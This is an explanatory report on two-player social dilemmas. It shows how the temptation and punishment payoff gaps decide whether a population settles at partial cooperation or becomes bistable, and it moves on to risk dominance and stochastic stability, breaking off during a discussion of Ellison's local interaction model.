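# Temptation-driven and punishment-driven social dilemmas: how payoffs produce bistability or partial cooperation

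## The four payoffs and the two incentives to defect

In a social dilemma, a group does best if everyone cooperates, but each member has some reason not to. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, reduces this problem to a two-player game. Each player either cooperates or defects (refuses to cooperate), and their two choices together determine what each gets.

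A player can have two reasons to defect. One is to exploit a partner who cooperates, and so gain more than mutual cooperation would bring. The other is to avoid being the only one who makes a sacrifice if the partner defects. These incentives can differ in strength, which affects the outcome when a whole population plays the game. Where cooperation can spread at all, a strong incentive to exploit cooperators usually leads to a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. A strong incentive to guard against defectors usually leads to everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, depending on how many people cooperated at the start.

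### One game and its payoffs

Bill owns a blue cap and would rather have a red one. Rose owns a red cap and would rather have a blue one. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to hand over the cap or keep it. The story comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), and it needs only a few numbers to become a game. Say that the cap a person already owns is worth 1 to them, the cap they want is worth 3, both caps together are worth 4, and a bare head is worth nothing. Handing over the cap counts as cooperating and keeping it as defecting. The payoffs to the player who chooses the row are then:

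| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 4 | P = 1 |

The game is symmetric, so the same payoff table applies to Bill and Rose. In the standard notation, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector, T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, and P is the punishment for mutual defection.

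Bill does better by keeping his cap whatever Rose does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Rose is in the same position. So both keep their caps and get 1, although each would have got 3 by swapping. Any game with T > R > P > S works this way, and game theorists call it a prisoner's dilemma. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners who can each confess and so betray the other.

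Many authors add a second condition, 2R > T + S. Without it, two players could do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) credits both conditions to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah's 1965 book on the game.

The prisoner's dilemma is the harshest social dilemma, and authors disagree about whether it is the only one. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) requires defection to give each player a higher payoff whatever the others do, and everyone to do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. With two players, only the prisoner's dilemma fits. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) uses a wider definition: R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and at least one of T > R and P > S. The wider definition is more useful here because it includes games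 with only one of the two incentives to defect.

### Why "punishment" is a misleading name

P, the "punishment" payoff, is what each player gets when both defect. Nobody imposes it or needs to notice who defected, and it need not be unpleasant. Bill and Rose, for example, go home with the caps they came with. The name is also misleading because a heavier punishment would normally discourage defection, whereas raising P with the other payoffs fixed makes defection more attractive, since a defector who meets another defector then gets more.

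The confusion still appears in print. *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback* (Chen, Zhang and Li, 2026) describes P as a punishment that suppresses defection if it is strong enough. In the paper's model, a higher P can help cooperators, but only because the payoffs change with the share of cooperators. When nearly everyone defects, the payoffs have changed so much that a lone cooperator earns P. P is then a reward for cooperating, so the result does not carry over to the game with fixed payoffs.

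In this report, a sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on a defector. The payoff P is not a sanction, and it is called punishment only because that is its conventional name in the literature. *Punishment in bipartite societies* (2026) models sanctions whose intensity can vary and whose cost falls on cooperators. Sanctions change the payoffs, so they can turn one game into another.

### The two gaps

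The two incentives to defect are differences between payoffs. The temptation gap, G = T − R, is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The punishment gap, F = P − S, is what a player saves by defecting against a defector.

In the cap story both gaps equal 1, so keeping your own cap adds 1 to your total whether or not your partner sends theirs. Small changes to the story make the gaps unequal. In game A, Bill and Rose are collectors who value the pair of caps at 5, and the day is mild enough that a bare head is worth 0.5. Now T = 5 and S = 0.5, so G = 2 and F = 0.5, and the main reason to defect is the chance of getting both caps. In game B, a second cap is nearly useless, so the pair is worth only 3.5, and the weather is freezing, so a bare head is worth −1. Then G = 0.5 and F = 2, and the main reason to defect is the risk of walking home without a cap. Mutual cooperation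 still brings 3 and mutual defection 1 in both games, and both are prisoner's dilemmas.

A game is temptation-driven, like game A, if G > F, and punishment-driven, like game B, if F > G. Rearranging the terms shows that G > F exactly when T + S > R + P.

This second form can be interpreted through a pair's joint earnings. In game A, two defectors earn 2 together, a cooperator and a defector earn 5.5, and two cooperators earn 6. The first player to cooperate adds 3.5 to the joint total and the second adds 0.5. In game B the joint totals are 2, 2.5 and 6, so the first cooperator adds 0.5 and the second adds 3.5. Cooperation has diminishing returns in a temptation-driven game and increasing returns in a punishment-driven one.

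The condition 2R > T + S is the same as G − F < R − P, so it limits how far the temptation gap can exceed the punishment gap. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (Kitts, Leal and colleagues, 2016) also imposes T + S > 2P, which is the same as F − G < R − P and limits how far the punishment gap can exceed the temptation gap. Games A and B satisfy both conditions, because their gaps differ by 1.5 and the limit is 2.

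### Four games from two signs

Either gap can also be negative, so these games fall into four kinds according to the signs of the two gaps. In all the examples below, R = 3 and P = 1, and only T and S vary.

| Game | Own move | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | G | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (game A) | Cooperate | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| | Defect | 5 | 1 | | |
| Prisoner's dilemma (game B) | Cooperate | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
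| | Defect | 3.5 | 1 | | |
| Snowdrift game | Cooperate | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| | Defect | 4 | 1 | | |
| Stag hunt | Cooperate | 3 | 0 | −0.5 | 1 |
| | Defect | 2.5 | 1 | | |
| Harmony game | Cooperate | 3 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| | Defect | 2 | 1 | | |

In the snowdrift game, also called chicken or hawk-dove, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would rather the other did the shovelling, so G is positive. But a driver who shovels alone gets home, which is better than staying stuck all night, so F is negative. Each driver therefore does best by doing the opposite of what the other does.

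The stag hunt goes back to a passage in Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is waiting for the stag, so G is negative, but a hunter who waits for the stag alone goes hungry, so F is positive. Each hunter does best by doing what the partner does. In the harmony game both gaps are negative, so cooperation always pays and there is no dilemma.

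A snowdrift game is always temptation-driven because its G is above zero and its F is below zero. A stag hunt is always punishment-driven because its F is above zero and its G is below zero. The prisoner's dilemma and the harmony game can be either type. The type is easy to overlook in the prisoner's dilemma because the payoffs have the same order in games A and B.

Game theorists usually look first for a game's Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one in a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual cooperation is the only one in a harmony game. Both are equilibria in the stag hunt. The snowdrift game has two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects. The snowdrift game and the stag hunt each have a further equilibrium in which both players choose at random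 with particular probabilities (Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci, 2009, *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*).

### Greed, fear and other names

Researchers took some time to separate the idea that a prisoner's dilemma contains two motives from the idea that it has a single degree of severity. Rapoport and Chammah's book supplied the payoff conditions, and in 1967 Rapoport proposed a single number, the K-index, for how much cooperation to expect. It is (R − P)/(T − S), the gain from mutual cooperation as a fraction of the whole range of payoffs. As Kitts and colleagues point out, the denominator is R − P plus the two gaps, G and F, so a unit of G counts as much as a unit of F. The index therefore does not distinguish Games A and B, which both have a K-index of 2/4.5, or about 0.44.

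Coombs (1973), in *A reparameterization of the prisoner's dilemma game*, described the player as facing a risk and an inducement to accept it, "sometimes interpretable as fear and greed respectively". He assumed that a hostile or benevolent partner would affect only the risk. Social psychologists adopted the two terms, including Robyn Dawes and his colleagues in experiments on groups in 1986. In 2002, the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache included them in their definition of a social dilemma, which requires greed (T > R), fear (P > S), or both. Baumann's fourth condition is the same requirement.

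Greed and fear remain the usual names for the two incentives, and *The strategy dynamics of collective systems* (2024) still has a section on "structural fear and greed" in two-player dilemmas. The names refer to differences between payoffs, though, and Kitts and colleagues expressly set aside any reference to feelings. This report uses "temptation-driven" and "punishment-driven" for the same contrast because less emotional labels make that easier to remember, particularly when the players are microbes. When reading the literature, it helps to check the payoffs behind the words, because Kitts and colleagues reverse the two in passing, describing the stag hunt as the game without fear and snowdrift as the one without greed.

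Physicists and engineers use another pair of names, which the engineer Jun Tanimoto has done much to develop. Ito and Tanimoto (2020), in *Dynamic utility*, distinguish a gamble-intending dilemma, in which players try to exploit their opponents, from a risk-averting dilemma, in which players try not to be exploited. They measure the two as (T − R)/(R − P) and (P − S)/(R − P). These values are 1 and 0.25 in game A, and 0.25 and 1 in game B. Doubling every payoff or adding a constant to all of them leaves both values unchanged. Because R − P is positive, dividing both gaps by it also preserves which is larger.

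Some other ways of scaling the gaps lack that property. Gächter and colleagues divide the temptation gap by T and the punishment gap by P. On that scale, game A scores 0.4 for temptation and 0.5 for risk, although its temptation gap is four times its punishment gap. These measures suit their study of how people respond when one incentive changes and the others stay fixed, but they are a poor guide to whether a game is temptation-driven.

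### From two players to a population

If two rational players meet once, defection is the better choice in both game A and game B, regardless of the size of the payoff gaps. The size of the gaps matters in evolutionary game theory, which deals with large populations where strategies that earn more become more common through reproduction or imitation.

The simplest assumption is a well-mixed population, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In a structured population, such as a network, players meet some partners more often than others. A stable state is a mix of strategies to which the population returns after a small disturbance, such as a few players switching strategy.

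Some games have one stable state and some have two. Partial cooperation is a stable state in which cooperators and defectors coexist. Bistability means that there are two stable states and the starting share of cooperators decides which one the population reaches. The tipping point is the share that separates the starting points leading to each state. If the tipping point between no cooperation and full cooperation is 40 per cent, for instance, a population that starts with 45 per cent cooperators ends up cooperating completely, and one that starts with 35 per cent ends up with no cooperators.

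In a well-mixed population with no other mechanism at work, cooperators die out in both game A and game B. The outcomes differ when something weakens both incentives to defect. If both incentives fall by 1, game A becomes the snowdrift game in the table and game B becomes the stag hunt.

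## How the two incentives produce bistability or partial cooperation

One equation for the share of cooperators explains why games A and B reach the same outcome in a well-mixed population but different outcomes once both incentives to defect weaken. The equation depends on the game only through the temptation gap and the punishment gap.

### From payoffs to change

Let x be the share of cooperators in a very large well-mixed population. Every player meets a cooperator with probability x and a defector with probability 1 − x. On average a cooperator therefore earns xR + (1 − x)S, and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the advantage of cooperating:

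advantage = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P) = −[xG + (1 − x)F]

The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of the temptation gap G and the punishment gap F. Nearly all the weight is on G when nearly everyone cooperates, because defectors then mostly meet cooperators, and on F when nearly everyone defects.

Now suppose that payoffs are growth rates, so that each strategy multiplies at a rate equal to what its users earn. The ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x), then grows at a rate equal to the advantage of cooperating. For the share itself, this means

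dx/dt = x(1 − x) × advantage = −x(1 − x)[xG + (1 − x)F]

This is the replicator equation for two strategies. It matches the usual rule that a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average, because a cooperator's payoff exceeds that average by (1 − x) times the advantage.

The equation also describes imitation, in which players occasionally compare payoffs with a randomly chosen player and, if that player earns more, copy their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The factor x(1 − x) appears because only comparisons between a cooperator and a defector can change a strategy, and these are rare when either type is rare.

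Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the equation in 1978, and Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named it in 1983. It had appeared earlier in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks, as Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) point out in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*. They also note that adding a constant to every payoff in one column of the table leaves the equation unchanged. For example, if everyone who meets a cooperator gets an extra 10, whatever they chose themselves, R and T both rise by 10 and G stays the same. The dynamics therefore depend on two payoff differences rather than on all four payoffs.

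*Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) lists the assumptions behind the replicator equation. The population is infinitely large, so random fluctuations have no effect. Players meet at random rather than interacting only with neighbours. Nobody mutates or experiments, and the change in a strategy's share is linear in the payoff difference.

People often overlook another assumption, that the game alone makes one type grow faster than the other. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, dropped this assumption in a model where crowding limits growth. One of their examples has the payoff order of a prisoner's dilemma, with G = 4 and F = 1. Defectors take over if both types would grow equally fast without the game. If cooperators would grow one and a half times as fast, the two types coexist, and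 solving the model's equations gives cooperators a share of about 18 per cent. The gaps alone don't predict the outcome in such a case, which matters most for microbes and cancer cells, where types often differ in more than one way.

### Where the population comes to rest

A rest point is a share of cooperators at which dx/dt is zero. Full defection and full cooperation are always rest points, because a strategy that nobody uses cannot multiply and nobody can copy it. Any other rest point must make the bracket zero:

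xG + (1 − x)F = 0, so x* = F/(F − G)

An interior rest point, with both types present, exists only when the gaps have opposite signs, because a weighted average of two numbers can be zero only if one is positive and the other negative. The snowdrift game and the stag hunt meet this condition. In a prisoner's dilemma, the formula gives an impossible share, such as −1/3 in game A or 4/3 in game B.

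Whether the population moves towards x* or away from it depends on how each type does when it is rare. A few cooperators among defectors multiply at the rate −F, so they spread if F is negative. A few defectors among cooperators multiply at the rate G, so they spread if G is positive. In the snowdrift game both conditions hold, so the population moves from either end towards x* and stays there. In the stag hunt neither condition holds, so whichever type is rare dies out and the population moves away from x* towards one end or the other. The same formula therefore gives the stable share of cooperators in a snowdrift game and the tipping point in a stag hunt.

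Hofbauer and Sigmund list three outcomes for two strategies: one displaces the other, the two coexist, or the population is bistable. The only other case is the trivial one in which both gaps are zero and the mix of strategies never changes.

The interior rest point x* is also the probability of cooperating in the mixed Nash equilibrium, where both players choose at random. The biologist John Maynard Smith proposed interpreting such a probability as the share of a population that always plays one strategy. This interpretation works well for the snowdrift game, but in the stag hunt the slightest disturbance drives the population away from the mixed equilibrium. This difference appears only in a model that describes how the population changes.

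### Two worked examples

Take a snowdrift game with R = 3, S = 1, T = 3.5 and P = 0. Its gaps are G = 0.5 and F = −1, so x* = −1/(−1 − 0.5) = 2/3. For the stag hunt, take the one from the table of four games, with R = 3, S = 0, T = 2.5 and P = 1. Its gaps are G = −0.5 and F = 1, so x* = 1/(1 + 0.5), which is also 2/3. The average payoffs at different shares of cooperators are:

| Share of cooperators | Snowdrift: cooperator | Snowdrift: defector | Stag hunt: cooperator | Stag hunt: defector |
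|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 66.7% | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.60 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 2.20 |

In the snowdrift game, cooperators earn more than defectors when fewer than two thirds of the population cooperate, because a driver who expects to meet someone unwilling to shovel does better by shoveling. Above two thirds, defectors earn more because so many others are willing to shovel. The population ends up with two thirds cooperators from any starting mix of the two.

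In the stag hunt, cooperation spreads only if enough of the population already cooperates. A population that starts with 60 per cent cooperators loses them all, because cooperators earn 1.8 and defectors 1.9, and the gap widens as cooperators disappear. If it starts with 70 per cent, cooperators earn 2.1 and defectors 2.05, so everyone ends up cooperating.

The payoff gaps in the two games are equal in size and opposite in sign, so at every share of cooperators the two populations change at the same speed in opposite directions. Both games have the same mixed-strategy equilibrium, cooperation with probability 2/3, so that equilibrium alone does not distinguish them.

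### Why the larger gap decides

The same pattern holds for any game of this kind. Rearranged, the advantage of cooperating is

advantage = −F + (F − G)x

Plotted against x, this is a straight line from −F when nobody cooperates to −G when everybody does. Its slope is F − G, which equals R + P − T − S.

A sloped straight line crosses zero at most once. If F exceeds G, the line rises, so each additional cooperator makes cooperating more attractive to everyone else. Cooperation declines below the crossing and spreads above it, which makes the crossing a tipping point. If G exceeds F, the line falls, so each additional cooperator makes cooperating less attractive. Cooperation then spreads below the crossing and declines above it, and the population settles at the crossing.

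The outcomes differ because of how the returns to cooperation change as more players cooperate. In a punishment-driven game the returns increase, so a player does better to cooperate when their partner already does, but in a temptation-driven game they diminish, so cooperating is most worthwhile when nobody else cooperates.

Whether the line crosses zero depends on its height. If it lies entirely below zero, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the slope affects only how fast cooperators disappear. If it lies entirely above zero, the game is a harmony game.

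*Transforming the Dilemma* (Taylor and Nowak, 2007) states the rule in terms of evolutionary stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few mutants playing another strategy cannot spread in a population that uses it. Cooperation is evolutionarily stable if G is negative, and defection is if F is positive. Both can be stable at the same time only if F is greater than G, and both can be unstable at the same time only if G is greater than F.

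### Games A and B

Game A has G = 2 and F = 0.5. The advantage of cooperating is −0.5 when cooperators are rare and falls to −2 when they are common. Game B has G = 0.5 and F = 2, so the advantage rises from −2 to −0.5 as cooperators become common. The advantage is always negative in both games, so defectors take over.

Cooperation falls quickly at first in game A and then lingers at a low level, while in game B it falls slowly at first and then quickly. We can measure time in units such that a payoff advantage of 1 multiplies the ratio of players using the better strategy to those using the worse one by about 2.7 per unit. Starting from 99 per cent cooperators, game A takes 2.6 units to bring cooperation down to 50 per cent and another 6.8 to bring it down to 1 per cent. In game B, the first stage takes 6.8 units and the second takes 2.6.

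Rapoport's index of cooperation is the same for both games. Grinberg and Hristova note that it is still useful for experiments with people, because players cooperate more often in games with a higher index. But the evolutionary outcome depends on the difference between the gaps, which needs a separate measure.

In psychology, Au, Lu and colleagues proposed an index r in *Risk and Prisoner's Dilemma* for the risk of cooperating relative to the risk of defecting, so that experimenters could vary risk while holding Rapoport's index constant. It compares the spread of a cooperator's possible payoffs with the spread of a defector's: r = (R − S)/[(R − S) + (T − P)]. Game A scores 0.38 and game B scores 0.62. Since R − S exceeds T − P exactly when R + P exceeds T + S, a game is punishment-driven exactly when r is above one half.

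Relatedness, repeated meetings and fixed neighbours can all weaken the incentives to defect, though not always equally. If both gaps shrink by the same amount, the whole line rises without changing slope, and it crosses zero once the reduction exceeds the smaller gap, which is 0.5 in both games.

| Both gaps fall by | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.5 | No cooperators | No cooperators |
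| 0.75 | Stable mixture, 1/6 cooperators | Tipping point at 5/6 |
| 1 | Stable mixture, 1/3 cooperators | Tipping point at 2/3 |
| 1.25 | Stable mixture, 1/2 cooperators | Tipping point at 1/2 |
| 1.5 | Stable mixture, 2/3 cooperators | Tipping point at 1/3 |
| More than 2 | Everyone cooperates | Everyone cooperates |

With a reduction of 1.25, a population that starts with 10 per cent cooperators rises to 50 per cent in game A and falls to zero in game B. A population that starts with 90 per cent cooperators falls to 50 per cent in game A and rises to full cooperation in game B.

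The two games also respond differently to gradual change. Suppose a few people always experiment with the other strategy, and the reduction grows slowly from zero. In game A, cooperation appears when the reduction passes 0.5 and increases steadily until everyone cooperates at 2. If the reduction then shrinks, cooperation falls along the same path. In game B, cooperation stays rare until the reduction reaches 2, then spreads through the whole population. If the reduction then shrinks, cooperation survives until the reduction drops below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 2, a population playing game B can therefore be in either state, depending on its history.

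If the two gaps shrink by different amounts, the sign rule still holds, but it applies to the gaps after the change. For example, if the temptation gap of game A shrinks by 2.25 and its punishment gap stays the same, G becomes −0.25 and F is still 0.5. The game is then a stag hunt with a tipping point at 2/3. Taylor and Nowak found that relatedness, competition between groups and network structure preserve a game's type in their models, whereas repeated meetings and reputation can turn a temptation-driven prisoner's dilemma into a bistable game.

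### The donation game as the borderline

The donation game, biologists' standard model of cooperation, falls exactly between the two types. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b, with b > c, and a defector gives nothing. The payoffs are R = b − c, S = −c, T = b and P = 0. The gaps T − R and P − S both equal c, because a cooperator gives up c whatever the partner does. Taylor and Nowak call this property "equal gains from switching".

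The original story of Bill and Rose is a donation game. Each can give the other a cap that is worth 1 to the giver and 3 to the recipient, so c = 1 and b = 3. Every payoff is 1 higher than in the standard game because each starts with a cap.

In the donation game, F − G is zero, so the advantage of cooperating is the same whatever the share of cooperators. If both gaps shrink by the same amount, defectors still win until the reduction exceeds c, and then cooperators replace them entirely. There is neither a stable mixture nor a tipping point. This makes the donation game convenient, because a single condition, such as a minimum ratio of benefit to cost, settles whether cooperation wins. But researchers who work only with the donation game cannot see stable mixtures or tipping points. Taylor and Nowak found both when they moved to the general prisoner's dilemma.

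A small extension of the donation game can make it either punishment-driven or temptation-driven. Stark (2010), in *Dilemmas of Partial Cooperation*, multiplies the benefit by a factor w when both players cooperate, following work by Hauert and colleagues on synergy and discounting. Mutual cooperation then gives R = wb − c, while the other three payoffs stay the same. The punishment gap is still c, but the temptation gap becomes c + (1 − w)b. If w is above 1, two cooperators produce more than twice the benefit of one, and the game is punishment-driven. If w is below 1, they produce less than twice the benefit, and the game is temptation-driven.

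In the cap story, where b = 3 and c = 1, the temptation gap falls to zero at w = 4/3, and any higher w makes the game a stag hunt. Lowering w never produces a snowdrift game, because helping a defector still costs c. A snowdrift game requires a lone cooperator to benefit from their own effort, as a driver who clears the snow does.

### Why the gaps need scaling

The replicator equation omits R − P, the payoff advantage of mutual cooperation over mutual defection. This is correct for a well-mixed population with no other mechanism at work, but not when players are more likely to meet others using the same strategy.

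In the cap story, R = 3 and P = 1. If the wanted cap is instead worth 11 and the pair 12, then R = 11, T = 12, S = 0 and P = 1. Both gaps, T − R and P − S, are 1 in either version, so the two populations behave identically under random meetings. The outcomes differ if one meeting in five always pairs players who make the same choice. In those meetings cooperators earn R − P more than defectors, and in the rest they earn 1 less. The advantage of cooperating is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 in the original story, so cooperation dies out. In the other version it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so everyone ends up cooperating.

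The size of a gap therefore means little until we know how much mutual cooperation is worth. In *Universal scaling for the dilemma strength in evolutionary games*, Wang, Kokubo and colleagues (2015) proposed dividing each gap by R − P, which gives the scaled gaps G/(R − P) and F/(R − P). Both are 0.5 in the original cap story and 0.1 in the version with the valuable cap.

Earlier measures of a dilemma's strength did not uniquely determine the outcome once a model included one of the five best-known mechanisms for cooperation: relatedness, repeated meetings, reputation, competition between groups, and networks. Wang and colleagues addressed this by proving that, for each of these mechanisms in an infinite well-mixed population, the stability conditions and the interior rest point depend only on the two scaled gaps. They proved a similar result for finite well-mixed populations, and their simulations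 supported it for spatial networks.

The exception is networks in which some players have far more neighbours than others. Luthi and colleagues explain that when players add up their payoffs over all their neighbours, raising every payoff by the same constant gives the best-connected players the largest bonus. This affects who copies whom, although adding a constant should make no difference.

Scaling does not move the interior rest point of the basic game, because dividing both gaps by the same positive number leaves F/(F − G) unchanged. But scaling lets us compare games on a common map. Ito and Tanimoto (2018) draw this map in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, with the scaled punishment gap on the horizontal axis and the scaled temptation gap on the vertical axis. Prisoner's dilemmas fill the upper right quarter, snowdrift games the upper left,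 stag hunts the lower right and harmony games the lower left.

Game A lies at (0.25, 1) and game B at (1, 0.25), on opposite sides of the diagonal where the gaps are equal. Shrinking both gaps by the same amount moves a game down and to the left, parallel to the diagonal, so neither game can cross the diagonal. Game A must pass through the snowdrift quarter, and game B through the stag hunt quarter, before reaching the harmony quarter. A donation game moves along the diagonal and passes through the corner where all four quarters meet. Ito and Tanimoto plot how each of the five mechanisms shifts the map. For example, repeated meetings can carry games across the line where the temptation gap is zero, but never across the line where the punishment gap is zero.

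### When a mixture pays better than full cooperation

A stable mixture can leave everyone worse off than full cooperation would. When both gaps of game A fall by 1, so that T becomes 4 and S becomes 1.5, one third of the population cooperates and everyone earns 2 on average. In the snowdrift example, two thirds cooperate and everyone earns 2.33. In both games, everyone would earn 3 if all cooperated.

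Some games do reward a mixture. The average payoff in a well-mixed population is

x²R + x(1 − x)(T + S) + (1 − x)²P

Starting from full cooperation, the first few defectors raise the average payoff exactly when T + S is greater than 2R. Each defection then adds more to the defector's payoff than it takes from the partner's. Any prisoner's dilemma with this property is temptation-driven, because 2R is greater than R + P, so T + S is too.

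Stark calls games of this kind dilemmas of partial cooperation and defines them by the condition that T + S exceeds both 2R and 2P. In his analysis the average payoff is highest when the share of cooperators is

[2P − (T + S)] / (2[(R + P) − (T + S)])

For example, if R = 3 and P = 1 as before, but T = 9 and S = 0, the average payoff is highest when 7/10 of players cooperate. It is then 3.45, compared with 3 under full cooperation.

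The population does not stay at this best share. At 70 per cent cooperators, a cooperator earns 2.1 on average and a defector 6.6, so defection spreads until nobody cooperates and everyone earns 1. More generally, when individuals meet at random, both types earn the same at any stable mixture, and cooperators earn a weighted average of R and S. If S is less than R, everyone at that mixture earns less than R, the payoff under full cooperation. The replicator dynamics therefore cannot settle on a mixture with a higher average payoff than full cooperation in such a game, even when such mixtures exist.

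Two players who meet repeatedly can do better by taking turns, with one defecting while the other cooperates. With T = 9 and S = 0, each earns an average of 4.5 per round. This is more than they would earn from steady cooperation or random mixing, because they avoid rounds in which both make the same choice. Stark points out that alternation is not an equilibrium if the players know how many rounds there will be, since each is always tempted to defect when it is their turn to cooperate. The players have to resist this temptation and also agree on who defects first.

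The prisoner's dilemma is one of three games in Stark's class. In the other two, which he calls Deadlock and Route Choice, mutual defection pays more than mutual cooperation, but a cooperator and a defector have the highest combined payoff. All three appear in the extended donation game when the second contribution is worth little, which means w below 2/3 when b = 3 and c = 1. Of the mechanisms Stark examined, only relatedness could let cooperators and defectors coexist in all three games.

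Researchers have mostly left these games aside. Many add the condition 2R > T + S to the prisoner's dilemma, which excludes these games by definition, and *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) still lists it among the requirements for any social dilemma. The condition makes full cooperation the best outcome for the group, so that more cooperation means a better outcome. Stark objects that many biological groups do not work this way. Worker insects serve a colony without reproducing, and in some mammals, such as meerkats, single animals watch for danger while the others feed. In groups like these, a division of labour can be worth more than everybody doing the same thing.

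## Chance, mistakes and small populations

The replicator equation does not include chance or mistakes. In a group of twenty, one cooperator who switches to defecting lowers the share of cooperators by five percentage points, whatever the payoffs. People also experiment, misjudge and copy others who are doing worse than they are. Such random changes can move a population from one stable state to the other in a punishment-driven game, and can end partial cooperation in a temptation-driven game.

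*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008) describes the two models that appear most often below. In the Moran process, one player at a time reproduces, with probability proportional to fitness, and the offspring replaces a randomly chosen player, so the population size N stays constant. Fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w, the intensity of selection, sets how much the game affects fitness relative to other factors. In the pairwise comparison process, a player compares payoffs with a randomly chosen role model and copies their strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(w × (own payoff − role model's payoff))). With w = 1, the player copies someone who earns 0.5 more 62 per cent of the time, and someone who earns 0.5 less 38 per cent of the time.

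### Risk dominance

Once accidents can move a population, it matters how far each stable state lies from the tipping point. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten supplied the usual measure in 1988. In a symmetric two-strategy game, a strategy is risk-dominant if it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Against such a partner a cooperator earns (R + S)/2 on average and a defector earns (T + P)/2, so cooperation is risk-dominant when

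R − T > P − S

The left side is what a hunter loses by abandoning a partner who waits for the stag, and the right side is what a hunter loses by waiting alone. In terms of the gaps, the condition is −G > F. Putting that into x* = F/(F − G) gives x* < 1/2, so more starting points lead to the risk-dominant state.

Two stag hunts will serve as examples, named here after their tipping points.

| | R | S | T | P | R − T | P − S | x* | Risk-dominant |
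|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds hunt | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 | Defection |
| Quarter hunt | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1/4 | Cooperation |

Everyone earns 3 under full cooperation and 1 under full defection in both hunts. In the two-thirds hunt, full defection is risk-dominant even though full cooperation is better for everyone. Harsanyi and Selten thought in 1988 that rational players of a stag hunt would choose the equilibrium with the higher payoff, but Harsanyi abandoned that view in 1995 and used risk dominance to select the equilibrium instead.

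### Why rare mistakes favour one state

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modelled players who usually switch to whichever strategy has the higher payoff, but who each have a small probability ε of doing something else. Without these mistakes, the population settles at full cooperation or full defection and stays there. Mistakes eventually move it out of either state, because at some point enough players err at the same time to push it past the tipping point.

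Escaping full defection and escaping full cooperation take different numbers of mistakes. Suppose 100 players all defect in the quarter hunt. If 25 of them cooperate by mistake at the same time, each remaining defector faces 25 cooperators among the 99 other players, just over a quarter, and earns more by cooperating. Returning to full defection takes 75 simultaneous mistakes. In the two-thirds hunt, it takes 67 mistakes to reach full cooperation and 34 to leave it.

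The probability of m simultaneous mistakes is roughly proportional to ε^m. If ε becomes ten times smaller, escape from cooperation in the two-thirds hunt becomes about 10^34 times rarer and escape from defection about 10^67 times rarer. The share of time the population spends defecting therefore approaches one as ε approaches zero. A state is called stochastically stable if its share of the time stays positive in this limit. In a large enough population, only the risk-dominant state is stochastically stable.

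Young (1993) reached the same result in *The Evolution of Conventions* with less well-informed players. Each chooses a best reply to an incomplete sample of others' past choices, and occasionally makes a mistake.

The result depends on how players learn, however. *Coordination Games and Local Interactions* (Weidenholzer, 2010) reports a contrary finding by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo. When players are paired at random and imitate successful strategies, the state with the higher payoff wins even if it is not risk-dominant. If two stray cooperators happen to meet, they both earn 3 while the defectors around them earn 1, so the others copy them. Players who work out a best reply would take into account that most partners still defect.

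### The wait, and Ellison's reply

A long-run prediction is of little use if it takes too long to come true. Suppose everyone starts out defecting in the quarter hunt, players reply to what they saw in the previous round, and each errs 5 per cent of the time. In a population of 20, five simultaneous mistakes are enough to tip the population into cooperation, and the average wait is about 390 rounds. In a population of 100, it takes 25 mistakes, and the average wait is about 55 billion rounds, or 150 million years at one round a day. Kandori and colleagues recognised this problem. One of their examples was the QWERTY keyboard, which independent mistakes by individual typists are very unlikely to displace, whatever its faults.

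Ellison (1993) replied in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that the wait depends on whom people meet. If everyone meets everyone, history determines the outcome in a large population over any realistic period. If people meet only a few neighbours, the risk-dominant strategy can take over quickly. Ellison put the players in a circle, each meeting the k nearest players on either side.

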